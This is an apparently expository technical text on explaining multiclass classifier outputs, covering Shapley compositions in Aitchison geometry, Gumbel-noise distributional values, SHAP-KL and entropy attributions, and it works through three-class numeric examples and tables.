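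Whether VAR keeps shared evidence depends on which classes are compared. With only the two similar classes, 0.5 is an equal share, so VAR removes the pixel. Subtraction can also keep shared evidence. If the three classes' values are 1, 1 and 0, subtracting the average of the other two values from the first gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as VAR's result. Both methods need a dissimilar class in the comparison to keep shared evidence, which is why one of VAR's automatic choices adds the least likely class to the most likely ones.

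Gupta and Arora expect some shared evidence to remain under their stricter competition too. Two classes rarely give a shared feature the same scores at every pixel, so each class wins some of its pixels. In their simulations with two partly similar classes, a substantial part of the winning class's score still came from the shared pixels. They also argue that classes often won't compete much. If each class's score is concentrated in 20% of the pixels and the two sets are unrelated, they overlap in only 4% of the picture. Similar classes such as husky and malamute would overlap far more, so this argument applies least to the classes that users most need to contrast.

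## Can one attribution describe how the whole probability vector moves?

One attribution can describe how the whole probability vector moves if the attribution is itself a probability vector. In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé and colleagues give each feature one such vector, called its Shapley composition. Multiplying the base output by these vectors class by class and renormalising, instead of adding, gives the prediction. Each vector holds the same information as the feature's class-centred logit attributions, so the method mainly offers a consistent way to read them together. Its main weakness is that it measures changes as ratios, so a feature can look very important just because it makes a negligible class even less likely.

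### Adding and scaling probability vectors

The simplex is the set of all probability vectors for a given number of classes. For three classes it is a triangle, with certainty about one class at each corner and the uniform prediction in the centre. Ordinary addition doesn't work here, because two probability vectors add up to a vector with a total of 2. In 1982 the statistician John Aitchison described a geometry for data in which only proportions matter, such as the chemical composition of rocks. Its version of addition multiplies two vectors class by class and divides by the total:

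p ⊕ q = (p₁q₁, …, pₘqₘ) / Σ pₖqₖ

Bayes' rule updates a belief in the same way, as Noé and colleagues point out. Suppose a doctor gives three diseases probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a test result has probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 under those diseases, respectively. Multiplying the two probabilities for each disease gives 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08. Dividing these products by their sum, 0.30, gives updated probabilities of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. A result that is equally likely under every disease changes nothing, so the uniform vector acts as zero does in addition.

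Scaling a probability vector p by a number α, written α ⊙ p, means raising every probability to the power α and renormalising. Doubling (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) this way gives (0.66, 0.24, 0.11). Scaling a softmax output by 1/T is the same as temperature scaling. Subtraction, written ⊖, divides one vector by the other class by class and renormalises.

Logarithms turn these operations into ordinary arithmetic. The centred log-ratio of class k is

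clrₖ(p) = log pₖ − (1/m) Σ log pⱼ

The centred log-ratios of p ⊕ q are those of p plus those of q, and scaling p by α multiplies its centred log-ratios by α. The Aitchison distance between two probability vectors is the straight-line distance between their centred log-ratios, and a vector's norm is its distance from the uniform vector. Each softmax log-probability is the class's logit minus a term that all classes share, so subtracting the average log-probability leaves the class's logit minus the average logit. Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* to show that logits have the same geometry as Aitchison's simplex if we ignore any constant added to all of them.

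*Compositional Synthetic Controls* (2026) illustrates how this distance differs from the usual one. Three regions divide their economies among services, industry and agriculture in shares of (82.5%, 15%, 2.5%), (72.5%, 25%, 2.5%) and (92.5%, 5%, 2.5%). The usual distance from the first region to each of the others is 0.14. The Aitchison distance is 0.48 to the second region and 0.95 to the third, because industry's share is 1.7 times as large in the second region as in the first, but a third as large in the third.

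A theorem supports this choice for softmax outputs. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, study the softmax probabilities by which language models distribute attention over words. They prove that the Aitchison distance is, up to a constant factor, the only distance with four properties:

- Adding the same vector to both sets of logits leaves the distance unchanged.
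- Multiplying both sets of logits by a number multiplies the distance by the size of that number.
- All classes count equally.
- Lengths obey the parallelogram law, as they do in ordinary geometry.

The theorem does not show whether an explanation needs these properties. The third property is the most debatable, because it gives a class with a probability of one in a million the same weight as the predicted class.

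### Shapley compositions

The definition takes the ordinary Shapley formula and replaces its arithmetic with Aitchison's. Let p(S) be the model's probability vector when only the features in S are present. The Shapley composition of feature i is

φᵢ = ⊕ weight(S) ⊙ [p(S ∪ {i}) ⊖ p(S)]

where the large sum, now made with ⊕, runs over every set S that leaves out i, and the weights are the usual ones. Noé and colleagues prove that this is the only attribution with linearity, symmetry and completeness in Aitchison's geometry. As with the ordinary Shapley value, uniqueness also requires the dummy axiom, since giving every feature an equal share of the change would satisfy the other three. Here the axiom gives the uniform vector to a feature that never changes the probabilities.

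### Softmax of the logit attributions

A Shapley composition is easy to compute from logit attributions. Three rules follow from the definition of softmax, for any two sets of logits a and b:

- softmax(a) ⊕ softmax(b) = softmax(a + b)
- softmax(a) ⊖ softmax(b) = softmax(a − b)
- α ⊙ softmax(a) = softmax(α × a)

Since p(S) is the softmax of the logits o(S), one can apply these rules to the definition and move softmax to the outside:

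φᵢ = softmax( Σ weight(S) × [o(S ∪ {i}) − o(S)] )

The expression in the brackets is the list of feature i's ordinary Shapley values for the logits, one per class. Its composition is therefore the softmax of its row in the logit table. Softmax removes any amount the classes share, so shift invariance comes for free, and the centred log-ratios of the composition are the class-centred attributions. For the three-class example, the results are:

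| Feature | Logit attributions | Shapley composition |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 0) | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) |
| B | (3, 3, 3) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |
| C | (−1, 1, 0) | (0.090, 0.665, 0.245) |

Multiplying the three vectors class by class and renormalising gives (0.245, 0.665, 0.090), which is the prediction. The base output is uniform here, so including it changes nothing.

The identity holds only if both calculations remove features in the same way. With several background inputs, the program has to average logits or log-ratios instead of probabilities.

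The entries of a composition are multipliers rather than probabilities the feature "gives" to each class. If the current prediction is p, adding the feature's vector changes class k to

pₖ × φᵢₖ / Σ pⱼ φᵢⱼ

A class's probability rises only if its multiplier exceeds the average multiplier, weighted by the current probabilities. With C present, the prediction is (0.090, 0.665, 0.245), so the average of A's multipliers is 0.090 × 0.665 + 0.665 × 0.245 + 0.245 × 0.090 = 0.245. This equals A's multiplier for class 2, so A leaves that class's probability unchanged. At the uniform baseline, the average is 0.333, so the same multiplier lowers the probability. One vector therefore explains both of A's effects on class 2, which no single number in the earlier tables could do. The explanation is exact because the example's logits are additive. In a model with interactions, the composition averages over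 different effects, as any Shapley value does.

Developers sometimes adapt a classifier to new class frequencies by multiplying each probability by a fixed factor and renormalising. This adds a constant to each logit, so it leaves all the compositions unchanged, but it can change the Shapley values of the probabilities. Temperature scaling, another common correction, divides every norm by T, so it cannot reorder the features by norm. In the earlier temperature example, raising T from 1 to 2 reduces the norm of D from 3.27 to 1.63 and the norm of E from 0.82 to 0.41. D still has the larger norm, although the two features' attributions for the probability of class 1 switched order.

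### Log-ratio coordinates and the component-wise theorem

Centred log-ratios always sum to zero, so one of them is redundant. Isometric log-ratio coordinates remove this redundancy while preserving all distances and angles. For three classes, a standard choice is

z₁ = (log p₁ − log p₂) / √2

z₂ = (log p₁ + log p₂ − 2 log p₃) / √6

The first compares class 1 with class 2, and the second compares these two together with class 3. In these coordinates, combining the vectors is ordinary addition:

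| Vector | z₁ | z₂ | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.71 | +1.22 | 1.41 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Prediction | −0.71 | +1.22 | 1.41 |

The coordinates also show that Shapley compositions are consistent with the component-wise theorem of Biccari and colleagues, because the two results use different kinds of addition. The theorem requires a separate Shapley value for each output. Every entry of a Shapley composition depends on all the classes, yet the composition satisfies the same axioms. If we treat z₁ and z₂ as the model's outputs, the theorem applies to them, and the composition consists of the ordinary Shapley value of each coordinate.

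The axioms fail for the raw probabilities. Measured from the uniform prediction, A's vector changes the probability of class 1 by +0.332 and C's changes it by −0.243. These changes sum to +0.089, but the probability falls by 0.089. Linearity also changes meaning. An ensemble's compositions are the averages, in Aitchison's sense, of its models' compositions if it averages their logits, but generally not if it averages their probabilities.

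A user therefore has to decide which changes should add up. To divide a rise of 33 percentage points among the features, the user should attribute the probabilities. Compositions are suitable if the user thinks of features as evidence that multiplies the odds.

### Norms, angles and projections

The norm of a composition measures how strongly a feature changes the ratios between classes, whichever classes it favours. Noé and colleagues demonstrate this on the Iris dataset, where a classifier identifies one of three species from four measurements of a flower. The compositions for the four measurements have norms of 1.27, 1.02, 0.36 and 0.28, so two measurements change the ratios much more than the other two.

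With three classes, the largest difference between a feature's effects on two logits is between 1.22 and 1.41 times the feature's norm. A norm of 1.27 means that the feature changes the probability ratio of the most affected pair of species by a factor of 4.7 to 6.0. For a norm of 0.28, the factor is 1.4 to 1.5. The features' norms do not add up to the norm of the total change, for the same reason that the lengths of the wind vectors did not add up to the wind speed.

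The angle between two features' attributions shows whether they push the prediction in similar directions. The cosine of this angle is 1 if both features favour the same classes in the same proportions, 0 if their directions are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The angle between A and C is 120 degrees, which gives a cosine of −0.5. They partly oppose each other because A favours class 1 over class 2 and C does the reverse.

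Noé and colleagues measure a feature's effect on one class by projecting the feature's composition onto a class-composition, which favours that class and treats the others equally. The projection equals the class-centred attribution times √(m / (m − 1)). For classes 1, 2 and 3, feature A's projections are +1.22, 0 and −1.22, and feature C's are −1.22, +1.22 and 0.

Like a class-centred attribution, a feature's projection onto a class can be positive even when the feature lowers that class's probability. This happens for husky in the earlier husky and malamute example. The full composition vector avoids this problem. Its entries are 0.007 for husky, 0.020 for malamute and 0.001 for each of the other 998 classes, so a reader who compares the two breeds can see that the feature favours malamute.

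Noé and colleagues also explain digit classifiers. An attribution vector for three classes can be drawn in two dimensions, and one for four classes in three, but one for all ten digits has nine coordinates. Readers must then rely on norms, angles and projections, each of which shows only part of the vector.

### Explanations that leave the simplex

One of Noé and colleagues' arguments for their method is that separate log-odds explanations for each class can leave the probability simplex. Completeness guarantees valid probabilities only once all the features are included. People often read an explanation by starting at the base output and adding one feature at a time, and the intermediate values may not be valid probabilities.

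This happens in the three-class example. The next table adds one feature's one-vs-rest log-odds attributions to the base log-odds and converts the results back to probabilities:

| Features added | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.643 | 0.287 | 0.109 | 1.04 |
| C | 0.082 | 0.712 | 0.287 | 1.08 |
| A and C | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 1 |

Attributions of raw probabilities, by contrast, give intermediate values that always sum to one but can be negative. If all the logit effects in the example were twice as large, the base output plus C's attribution would give class 1 a probability of −0.20. *Compositional Synthetic Controls* raises the same objection to additive models of economic shares. Compositions avoid both problems because multiplying positive numbers and renormalising always gives a valid probability vector.

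This is a good reason to use compositions for a step-by-step chart, but a weaker argument that they are more accurate. In a model with interactions, combining the base output with A's composition may not give the model's output when only A is present, so a valid probability vector can still misdescribe the model.

### Changes among very unlikely classes

Because this geometry depends only on the ratios between probabilities, a fall from 0.001 to 0.000001 counts as a large change. For example, suppose a classifier with three classes has a base output of (0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001). Feature F raises the logit of class 1 by 1 and lowers that of class 2 by 1. Feature G lowers the logit of class 3 by 6.

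| Feature | Probabilities with this feature alone | Norm of composition | Attribution for the probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.880, 0.119, 0.0006 | 1.41 | +0.381 |
| G | 0.500, 0.500, 0.000002 | 4.90 | +0.0005 |

F determines which class the model predicts, while G hardly changes any probability. Yet G's norm is 3.5 times as large, so someone who ranks features by norm to explain the prediction would wrongly put G above F.

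The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights each class by its probability, gives the opposite ranking. Its value from the base output is 0.43 for F and 0.005 for G. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove limits on how far the two measures can differ. The squared Aitchison distance is always at least twice the divergence and, if no probability is below τ, at most 4(log τ)² / τ times the divergence. With 1,000 classes, τ can't exceed 0.001, so this factor is at least 190,000.

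Nielsen and colleagues also give a reason to care about the unlikely classes. They trained small networks to imitate larger ones, using either the divergence or the distance between logits as the loss. The networks trained on logits preserved more of the larger networks' internal representations and let linear classifiers recover more human-interpretable concepts. Ratios among unlikely classes therefore contain information about what a network has learned, even when they barely affect its prediction. This makes norms better suited to studying the network than to explaining a decision.

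*The Information-Geometric Perspective of Compositional Data Analysis* (2020) describes a distance that allows a compromise. It raises the probabilities to a power β and renormalises them before comparing them. With equal class weights, β = 1 gives the usual distance between probabilities, and the limit as β approaches 0 is proportional to the Aitchison distance. F's change from the base output is 440 times as large as G's at β = 1, 13 times as large at β = 0.5 and 0.29 times as large in the limit. A user could compute ordinary Shapley values for the transformed probabilities, though completeness would then hold on a scale that few readers know.

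### Zero probabilities

The Aitchison distance is undefined when a probability is exactly zero, because zero has no logarithm. *The chiPower transformation* (2022) names zeros and the difficulty of interpreting log-ratios as the main disadvantages of the approach. In exact arithmetic, softmax never returns zero, and a program that starts from the logits avoids the problem. But a random forest can return zero when none of its trees supports a class, and software given only rounded probabilities may also receive zeros.

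The usual remedy is to replace zeros with a small number. Papamichalis and Ruane use 10⁻⁶ and check their results with values ten times larger and smaller. The choice of number can change an attribution a lot. If a model returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), the norm of its prediction is 8.8 with a replacement of 10⁻⁵ and 12.6 with 10⁻⁷. Features that reduce a class's probability to zero therefore get norms that depend mostly on an arbitrary constant.

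*Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement* (2023) avoids logarithms by dividing each proportion by a typical value and subtracting 1. The resulting distance is defined even when some proportions are zero, and it is close to Aitchison's when the vectors are similar. It could be a reasonable alternative for classifiers that return many zeros, but unlike Aitchison's, it has no simple link to logits.

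### Many classes and subclasses

The norm also depends on how finely the developer divides the classes. In the three-class example, A and C both have a norm of 1.41. Suppose the developer splits class 3 into two subclasses that always share its probability equally. The probabilities of classes 1 and 2 stay the same for every input, but A's norm rises to 1.66 while C's remains 1.41. A now looks more important than C only because it lowers two entries instead of one.

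This is related to an old dispute about log-ratio methods. Their supporters argue that results about some parts of a whole should not depend on whether the analysis includes the other parts. Dropping a part leaves the ratios between the remaining parts unchanged, but it can change the distance between two vectors. In an example from Papamichalis and Ruane, the distance between (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) is 1.10, but dropping the first part and renormalising reduces it to zero. *A Jensen-Shannon divergence based k-NN algorithm for missing value imputation* (2026) quotes Scealy and Welsh's objection that the principle "is not actually satisfied by the log-ratio methods it is intended to justify".

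If the classes form a natural hierarchy, coordinates that follow it make a long vector easier to read. Yamada and colleagues construct such coordinates for any tree of classes. At each branching point, they compare the groups below it. The squared norm of a composition then splits exactly into one part per branching point. In the three-class example, a tree that first separates class 3 from the others and then class 1 from class 2 gives the following shares:

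| Feature | Class 3 against the others | Class 1 against class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 25% |
| C | 0% | 100% |

A mostly separates class 3 from the other two, and C only affects the choice between classes 1 and 2. For an image classifier, the same calculation could separate the evidence that a picture shows a dog from the evidence for its breed. However, the calculation compares groups by their geometric means, so an extremely unlikely breed counts as much as the predicted one. Yamada and colleagues tested their coordinates mainly on data about microbes and cell types, and describe using them with softmax classifiers as an open direction.

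*GeoCoDA* (2023) cites a review of forty years of research which found that good practice does not require isometric log-ratio coordinates. For an attribution, simple ratios between pairs of classes (the one-rival contrasts) are often clearer, and together they contain the same information as the composition.

### Estimation and evidence

To estimate the compositions, Noé and colleagues sample the values of absent features as if the features were independent. In the Iris data, long petals are usually wide, so this sampling can create flowers with long, narrow petals, unlike any in the training data. Ordinary Shapley values have the same problem, but log-ratios can make it worse because a near-certain prediction for one unrealistic flower can dominate the average.

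There is still little evidence that the method helps people. Noé and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstrations are small. The examples show how to read the vectors but do not test whether readers understand a model better than they would with a table of class-centred logits. The uniqueness theorem cannot settle this either, because the table and the vectors contain the same information.

Later work has developed the mathematics more than it has tested the explanations. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) uses the same geometry to define calibration for more than two classes. It cites Shapley compositions as an application and calls separate one-vs-rest analyses suboptimal, but does not evaluate the explanations.

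*From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) comes closer to a practical test. It studies weighted naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence, and measures the distance between two inputs by comparing their features' contributions to the log-odds. If the contributions for each class are kept separate, this distance equals the distance between the inputs' Shapley vectors. On twelve datasets, assigning each input the class of its nearest neighbour by this distance gave good predictions. The vectors therefore retain useful information about the classes, though this is little evidence of how well people can interpret them.

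*A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs* (Langbein, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) develops a more general theory, in which attributions can be vectors or whole curves in any Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles like those of ordinary geometry. Aitchison's simplex is such a space, so in principle the theory covers softmax probabilities. Users can also combine related outputs, such as those for the hours around a peak in electricity demand, with weights they choose. They could combine log-ratios for similar classes in the same way, but the paper's experiments concern outputs that change over time, such as energy demand and market volatility.

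*Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) also explains the whole output distribution, but its attributions are random variables rather than probability vectors.

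## How can attributions show changes of predicted class or of uncertainty?

Attributions can show changes of class if one treats the prediction as a random label drawn with the softmax probabilities. A feature's attribution is then a table of how likely it is to switch the label from each class to every other class. To show changes of uncertainty, a user can attribute one number computed from all the probabilities, such as their entropy. This explanation is shorter but doesn't show which class gained probability. Explanations for one chosen class do show this, but they can make that class look more likely than it is if they list only the highest-ranked features.

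### Flipping a random label

Franceschi and colleagues call their attributions distributional values. Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and adding a feature raises the probability of class 1 from 0.2 to 0.7. The method draws a number ε uniformly between 0 and 1 and chooses class 1 if ε is no larger than the probability of class 1. It uses the same ε with and without the feature, so the feature flips the label from 0 to 1 if ε is between 0.2 and 0.7, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The probability of a flip is therefore 0.5, which equals the rise in the probability of class 1.

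With a separate draw for each label, chance alone would cause some flips. The label would go from 0 to 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and from 1 to 0 with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Even a feature that left the probability at 0.7 would appear to flip the label 42% of the time, whereas with a shared draw it would never do so.

To get the full attribution, the method averages these flips over all orders in which features can be added, as for the Shapley value. With two classes, this only requires separating the rises from the falls:

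- The probability of a flip to class 1 is the average rise, counting falls as zero.
- The probability of a flip to class 0 is the average fall, counting rises as zero.
- The ordinary Shapley value is the first probability minus the second.
- The overall importance of the feature is their sum, the probability of any flip.

The importance score is most useful when a feature's effects cancel. Franceschi and colleagues use the *xor* function as an example, with both features false at the baseline and true at the input. Whichever feature is switched to true first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other lowers it back to 0. Each feature's Shapley value is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero. Its distributional value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its importance is 1, the maximum. Both results are correct, because the Shapley values divide the overall change in output, which is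 zero, while the importance reflects that each feature changes the output in either order.

The random label can flip without a change in the model's top class. For example, a feature that raises a probability from 0.2 to 0.4 flips the label 20% of the time but leaves the top class the same. To count only changes of the top class, a user could first divide the logits by a temperature close to zero.

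### Switches between several classes

With three or more classes, Franceschi and colleagues add a random number to each logit and choose the class with the highest total. If the numbers are drawn independently from a standard Gumbel distribution, each class is chosen with its softmax probability. Again, the numbers are the same with and without the feature. In the three-class example, suppose the draws are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5. At the baseline, where all logits are zero, class 3 wins. Feature A raises the logits by 2, 1 and 0, so the totals become 2.2, 1.9 and 1.5, and the label switches from class 3 to class 1.

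The probabilities of these switches have an exact formula. Let βⱼ and αⱼ be the logits of class j before and after adding the feature, and let νⱼ = αⱼ − βⱼ. Number the classes so that ν₁ is the largest and νₘ the smallest. A label can switch only to a class whose logit rose more, so from a class s to a class r with a lower number. The probability is

P(s → r) = exp(αᵣ + βₛ) × (tᵣ + … + tₛ₋₁)

tₖ = (1 / Vₖ) × [1 / (Uₖ + Vₖ exp(νₖ₊₁)) − 1 / (Uₖ + Vₖ exp(νₖ))]

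where Uₖ is the sum of exp(αⱼ) over classes 1 to k, and Vₖ is the sum of exp(βⱼ) over the remaining classes. (This is a simplified form of Franceschi and colleagues' expression.) When A comes first, U₁ = e² = 7.389 and V₁ = 2, so t₁ = 0.0164. The probability of a switch from class 2 to class 1 is therefore 7.389 × 0.0164 = 0.121. When A comes after C, the same calculation gives 0.089, and the average is 0.105. The full table is:

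| Switch | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 → class 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.302 |
| Class 1 → class 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Class 2 → class 1 | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 2 → class 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 3 → class 1 | 0.138 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 3 → class 2 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.074 |
| Any switch (importance) | 0.304 | 0 | 0.406 |

Feature A moves the label from class 3 to class 2 with probability 0.061, and from class 2 to class 1 with probability 0.105. The difference, −0.044, is A's ordinary attribution for the probability of class 2. In general, the probability that a feature switches the label into a class, minus the probability that it switches the label out, equals the feature's Shapley value for that class's probability. The probability table can therefore be computed from the switch table, which also shows which classes the probability moved between. Feature B gets zero everywhere because of shift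 invariance.

The importance scores do not satisfy completeness. In this example, they add up to 0.710, but the label differs between the baseline and the full input with probability 0.365.

### The switches depend on the noise

Franceschi and colleagues state that distributional values do not depend on how the noise produces the labels, as long as every class has the right probability. This is true of their expected values, but not of the switches. Suppose C is present and A is added, which changes the probabilities from (0.090, 0.665, 0.245) to (0.245, 0.665, 0.090). Instead of Gumbel noise, one could divide the line from 0 to 1 into a segment for each class and draw a single number, as in the two-class case. The order of the segments then affects the result:

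| Noise | Class 2 → 1 | Class 3 → 1 | Class 3 → 2 | Any switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.089 | 0.066 | 0.089 | 0.244 |
| One number, segments in order 1, 2, 3 | 0.155 | 0 | 0.155 | 0.309 |
| One number, segments in order 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0.155 | 0 | 0.155 |

In every row, class 1 gains 0.155, class 3 loses 0.155 and class 2 stays the same. The model's probabilities determine these net changes, but not how much probability moved between each pair of classes. Gumbel noise is a sensible convention because it doesn't depend on the order of the classes and every switch goes to a class whose logit rose more than that of the class it replaced. But importance scores should be compared only if they were computed with the same noise.

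### Case studies with images, text and tables

A model with m classes has m(m − 1) possible switches from one class to another, or 999,000 for a thousand classes. For their ImageNet examples, Franceschi and colleagues therefore kept the 25 most probable classes and merged the others into one. In a picture that the network classified as an Egyptian cat, the ears and tail switched the label from "fox squirrel" to the cat, and parts of the face switched it from a terrier to the cat. For a handwritten 8 that another network classified correctly, separate maps showed the pixels that distinguished it from a 3 or a 2. The maps can also help explain errors. In a picture of a desktop computer that the ImageNet network labelled "monitor", the base of the screen favoured the wrong label.

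They tested the maps on the images of the 8 and the desktop computer by blacking out pixels, starting with those most likely to switch the label from a rival class to the class of interest. This lowered the probability of the class of interest and raised the rival's. Choosing pixels by the ordinary Shapley values for either class generally changed the probabilities more slowly or changed only one of them. Two images are too few to establish a general advantage, and attributions for the difference between two logits would be a more natural comparison than attributions for one class.

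For language models, they compared sentences about a woman with the same sentences about a man, averaged over several phrasings. They limited the next words to about a hundred options, and measured how often changing the subject from "he" to "she" switched the word:

| Sentence | Model | Any switch | Most likely switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She works as a …" | GPT-2 | 0.801 | Pilot → nurse, 0.295 |
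| "She works as a …" | GPT-2 XL | 0.458 | Lawyer → nurse, 0.072 |
| "She wanted to go to the … with friends" | GPT-2 | 0.280 | Game → school, 0.100 |
| "She wanted to go to the … with friends" | GPT-2 XL | 0.126 | Bar → house, 0.061 |

Gender changed the larger model's predictions less often for both sentences. The word pairs need more cautious interpretation because they depend on the Gumbel noise. A switch from "pilot" to "nurse" means that, in at least one phrasing, the female subject raised the score for "nurse" more than the score for "pilot", but not all of this probability necessarily came from "pilot".

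A final example used a random forest that predicts whether a person has a high income. For one person whom the model misclassified, the Shapley value of race was close to zero, but its distributional value had a clearly nonzero variance, so race raised the probability in some combinations of features and lowered it in others. An auditor who relied on the Shapley value could have missed the effect of race. The model correctly classified 46.1% of Black high earners and 60.7% of white high earners. Changing only the recorded race moved these rates to 53.8% and 57.3%.

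For about 80% of the Iris training examples, ranking features by importance score gave a different order from ranking them by total absolute Shapley value. The top feature also differed in about a third of these cases.

### Distance from the full prediction

A table of switches is long, so several methods attribute a single number instead. Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov (2021), in *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions*, measure how far the prediction with some of the features is from the prediction with all of them. A feature gets credit for reducing this distance. If D is the distance and p(S) the prediction with the features in S, the attribution is the ordinary Shapley value of

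v(S) = −D(p(S), p(all features))

The attributions add up to the distance between the base output and the full prediction, so completeness holds. One could instead measure how far each feature moves the prediction, but these distances are never negative and generally add up to more than the distance from the base output to the full prediction, because a move away from the full prediction and the move back would both add to the sum.

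Utkin and colleagues accept that a feature can move the prediction a long way and get no credit. Suppose the full prediction is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and a feature changes a partial prediction from (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). This moves most of the probability from class 2 to class 3, but brings the partial prediction no closer to the full one. Utkin and colleagues also propose measuring the distance to (1, 0, …, 0), which represents certainty about the predicted class. If the distance D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the partial prediction from this certain one, the method attributes the log-probability of the predicted class.

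They focus mainly on models with little training data, whose probabilities are themselves uncertain. They replace each probability p with a range from (1 − ε)p to (1 − ε)p + ε, where ε shrinks as the amount of data grows. With ε = 0.05, a probability of 0.665 becomes a range from 0.632 to 0.682. Each Shapley value then also becomes a range, and completeness helps to narrow it.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, use the same idea with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and call the method SHAP-KL:

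v(S) = −Σ pₖ(all features) × log [pₖ(all features) / pₖ(S)]

In the three-class example, adding A first moves the prediction away from the final one (−0.154), while adding it after C moves the prediction towards the final one (+0.155). These effects nearly cancel, so A's attribution is almost zero, although A switches the label 30% of the time. C gets the rest of the total, 0.266.

### Entropy

Attributing a prediction's entropy, which measures how evenly its probability is distributed over the classes, shows which features made the model more or less certain. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, motivate this with an outcome whose average depends only on a feature X and whose spread depends only on a feature Z. Ordinary attributions of the predicted average assign nothing to Z, although Z determines how far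 the outcome is likely to be from the prediction.

The next table compares the attributions for the three-class example:

| Number attributed | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 2 | −0.044 | 0 | +0.376 | +0.332 |
| Closeness to the full prediction (SHAP-KL) | 0.000 | 0 | +0.266 | +0.266 |
| Reduction in entropy | +0.133 | 0 | +0.133 | +0.266 |

The last two totals are equal because the base output is uniform. A and C reduce the entropy equally, even though A alone makes class 1 the most likely and C alone makes class 2 the most likely. The predictions with A, with C and with both contain the same three probabilities in different orders, and entropy does not depend on the order. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* similarly criticizes divergences for measuring the strength of a feature's effect but losing its direction.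 Shapley compositions keep the direction. A user who attributes entropy should therefore also show the attributions for each class.

With several background inputs, the user must choose whether to compute the entropy before or after averaging. Suppose a model gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 for one background input and 0.01 for another. The entropy of the average prediction is 0.693, the maximum for two classes, but the average entropy is 0.056. Attributions based on the entropy of the average prediction explain how much information the features provide about the class, while those based on the average entropy explain why the prediction for this input is more or less certain than usual. Watson and colleagues use average entropy in their experiments. A standard Shapley program can compute these attributions if the user wraps the model in a function that returns its entropy.

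The same arithmetic can be used to separate two sources of uncertainty when several models make a prediction together. The data are probably ambiguous if each model is uncertain, whereas more training data might help if each is certain but they disagree, as with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Watson and colleagues measure ambiguity by the models' average entropy (0.056 in this example) and disagreement by the entropy of their average prediction minus their average entropy (0.637). By linearity, a feature's attribution for disagreement is its attribution for the entropy of the average prediction minus its attribution for the average entropy.

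Watson and colleagues generated data in which five features determined the average outcome and five others its spread. For each quantity, the features that did not affect it received attributions clustered around zero. With half of the data deleted, the attributions still distinguished the features that affected the spread from the others better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.682. In another experiment, the researchers added noise to one feature in the test data of four classification problems, and the entropy attributions identified the altered feature. These attributions are therefore useful for finding out why a model has become uncertain, even before anyone knows the correct labels.

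### How an explanation can make its class look likelier

People often see only the highest-ranked features, such as highlighted words in a medical record. If the ranking is for one class, this hides the features that count against that class. Jethani and colleagues developed SHAP-KL to address this problem.

In the three-class example, suppose someone explains each class by showing only the feature with the highest attribution for its probability:

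| Class explained | Feature shown | Probability with this feature alone | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.665 | 0.245 |
| 2 | C | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| 3 | B | 0.333 | 0.090 |

Two classes look much more likely than they are, and none looks less likely. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 55% risk of returning to hospital. If the explanation omits "denies" from a note saying that the patient denies chest pain, the risk might appear to be 80%.

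The problem is worse if the explanation is for the correct label, because the choice of features then depends on the answer. Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage. In their proof, a feature x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, x₂ is always 1/2, and the label is 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂) / 2. The explanation shows x₁ if x₁ supports the correct label, and x₂ otherwise. If x₁ = 0.1, the label is 1 with probability 0.3. But when the label is 1, the explanation shows only x₂, and given x₂ alone the probability is 0.5. Showing one feature instead of both therefore never makes the correct label look less likely, and sometimes makes it look more likely.

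This can't happen on average if the explanation depends only on the input, because the selected features are then computed from the input, and processing an input cannot add information about the label. But explanations for the predicted class can still exaggerate its probability in individual cases. In another example, the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 when two binary features are both 0, but the explanation shows only the second feature, which on its own implies 0.9.

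### Tests on medical data

To measure leakage, Jethani and colleagues trained a model to predict the label from any subset of the features. They gave it increasing numbers of each explanation's highest-ranked features and recorded the log-probability it assigned to the correct label. They used heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries.

When the explanations were for the correct label, many of the seven single-class methods, which included SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, gave better predictions with some of the features than the model gave with all of them. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, a faster version that trains a network to produce the attributions, generally did not. They did slightly better than the full model in two cases. Because these two methods cannot leak the label on average, errors in the trained model must be the cause. The single-class methods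 beat the full model by more, so such errors probably explain only part of their advantage.

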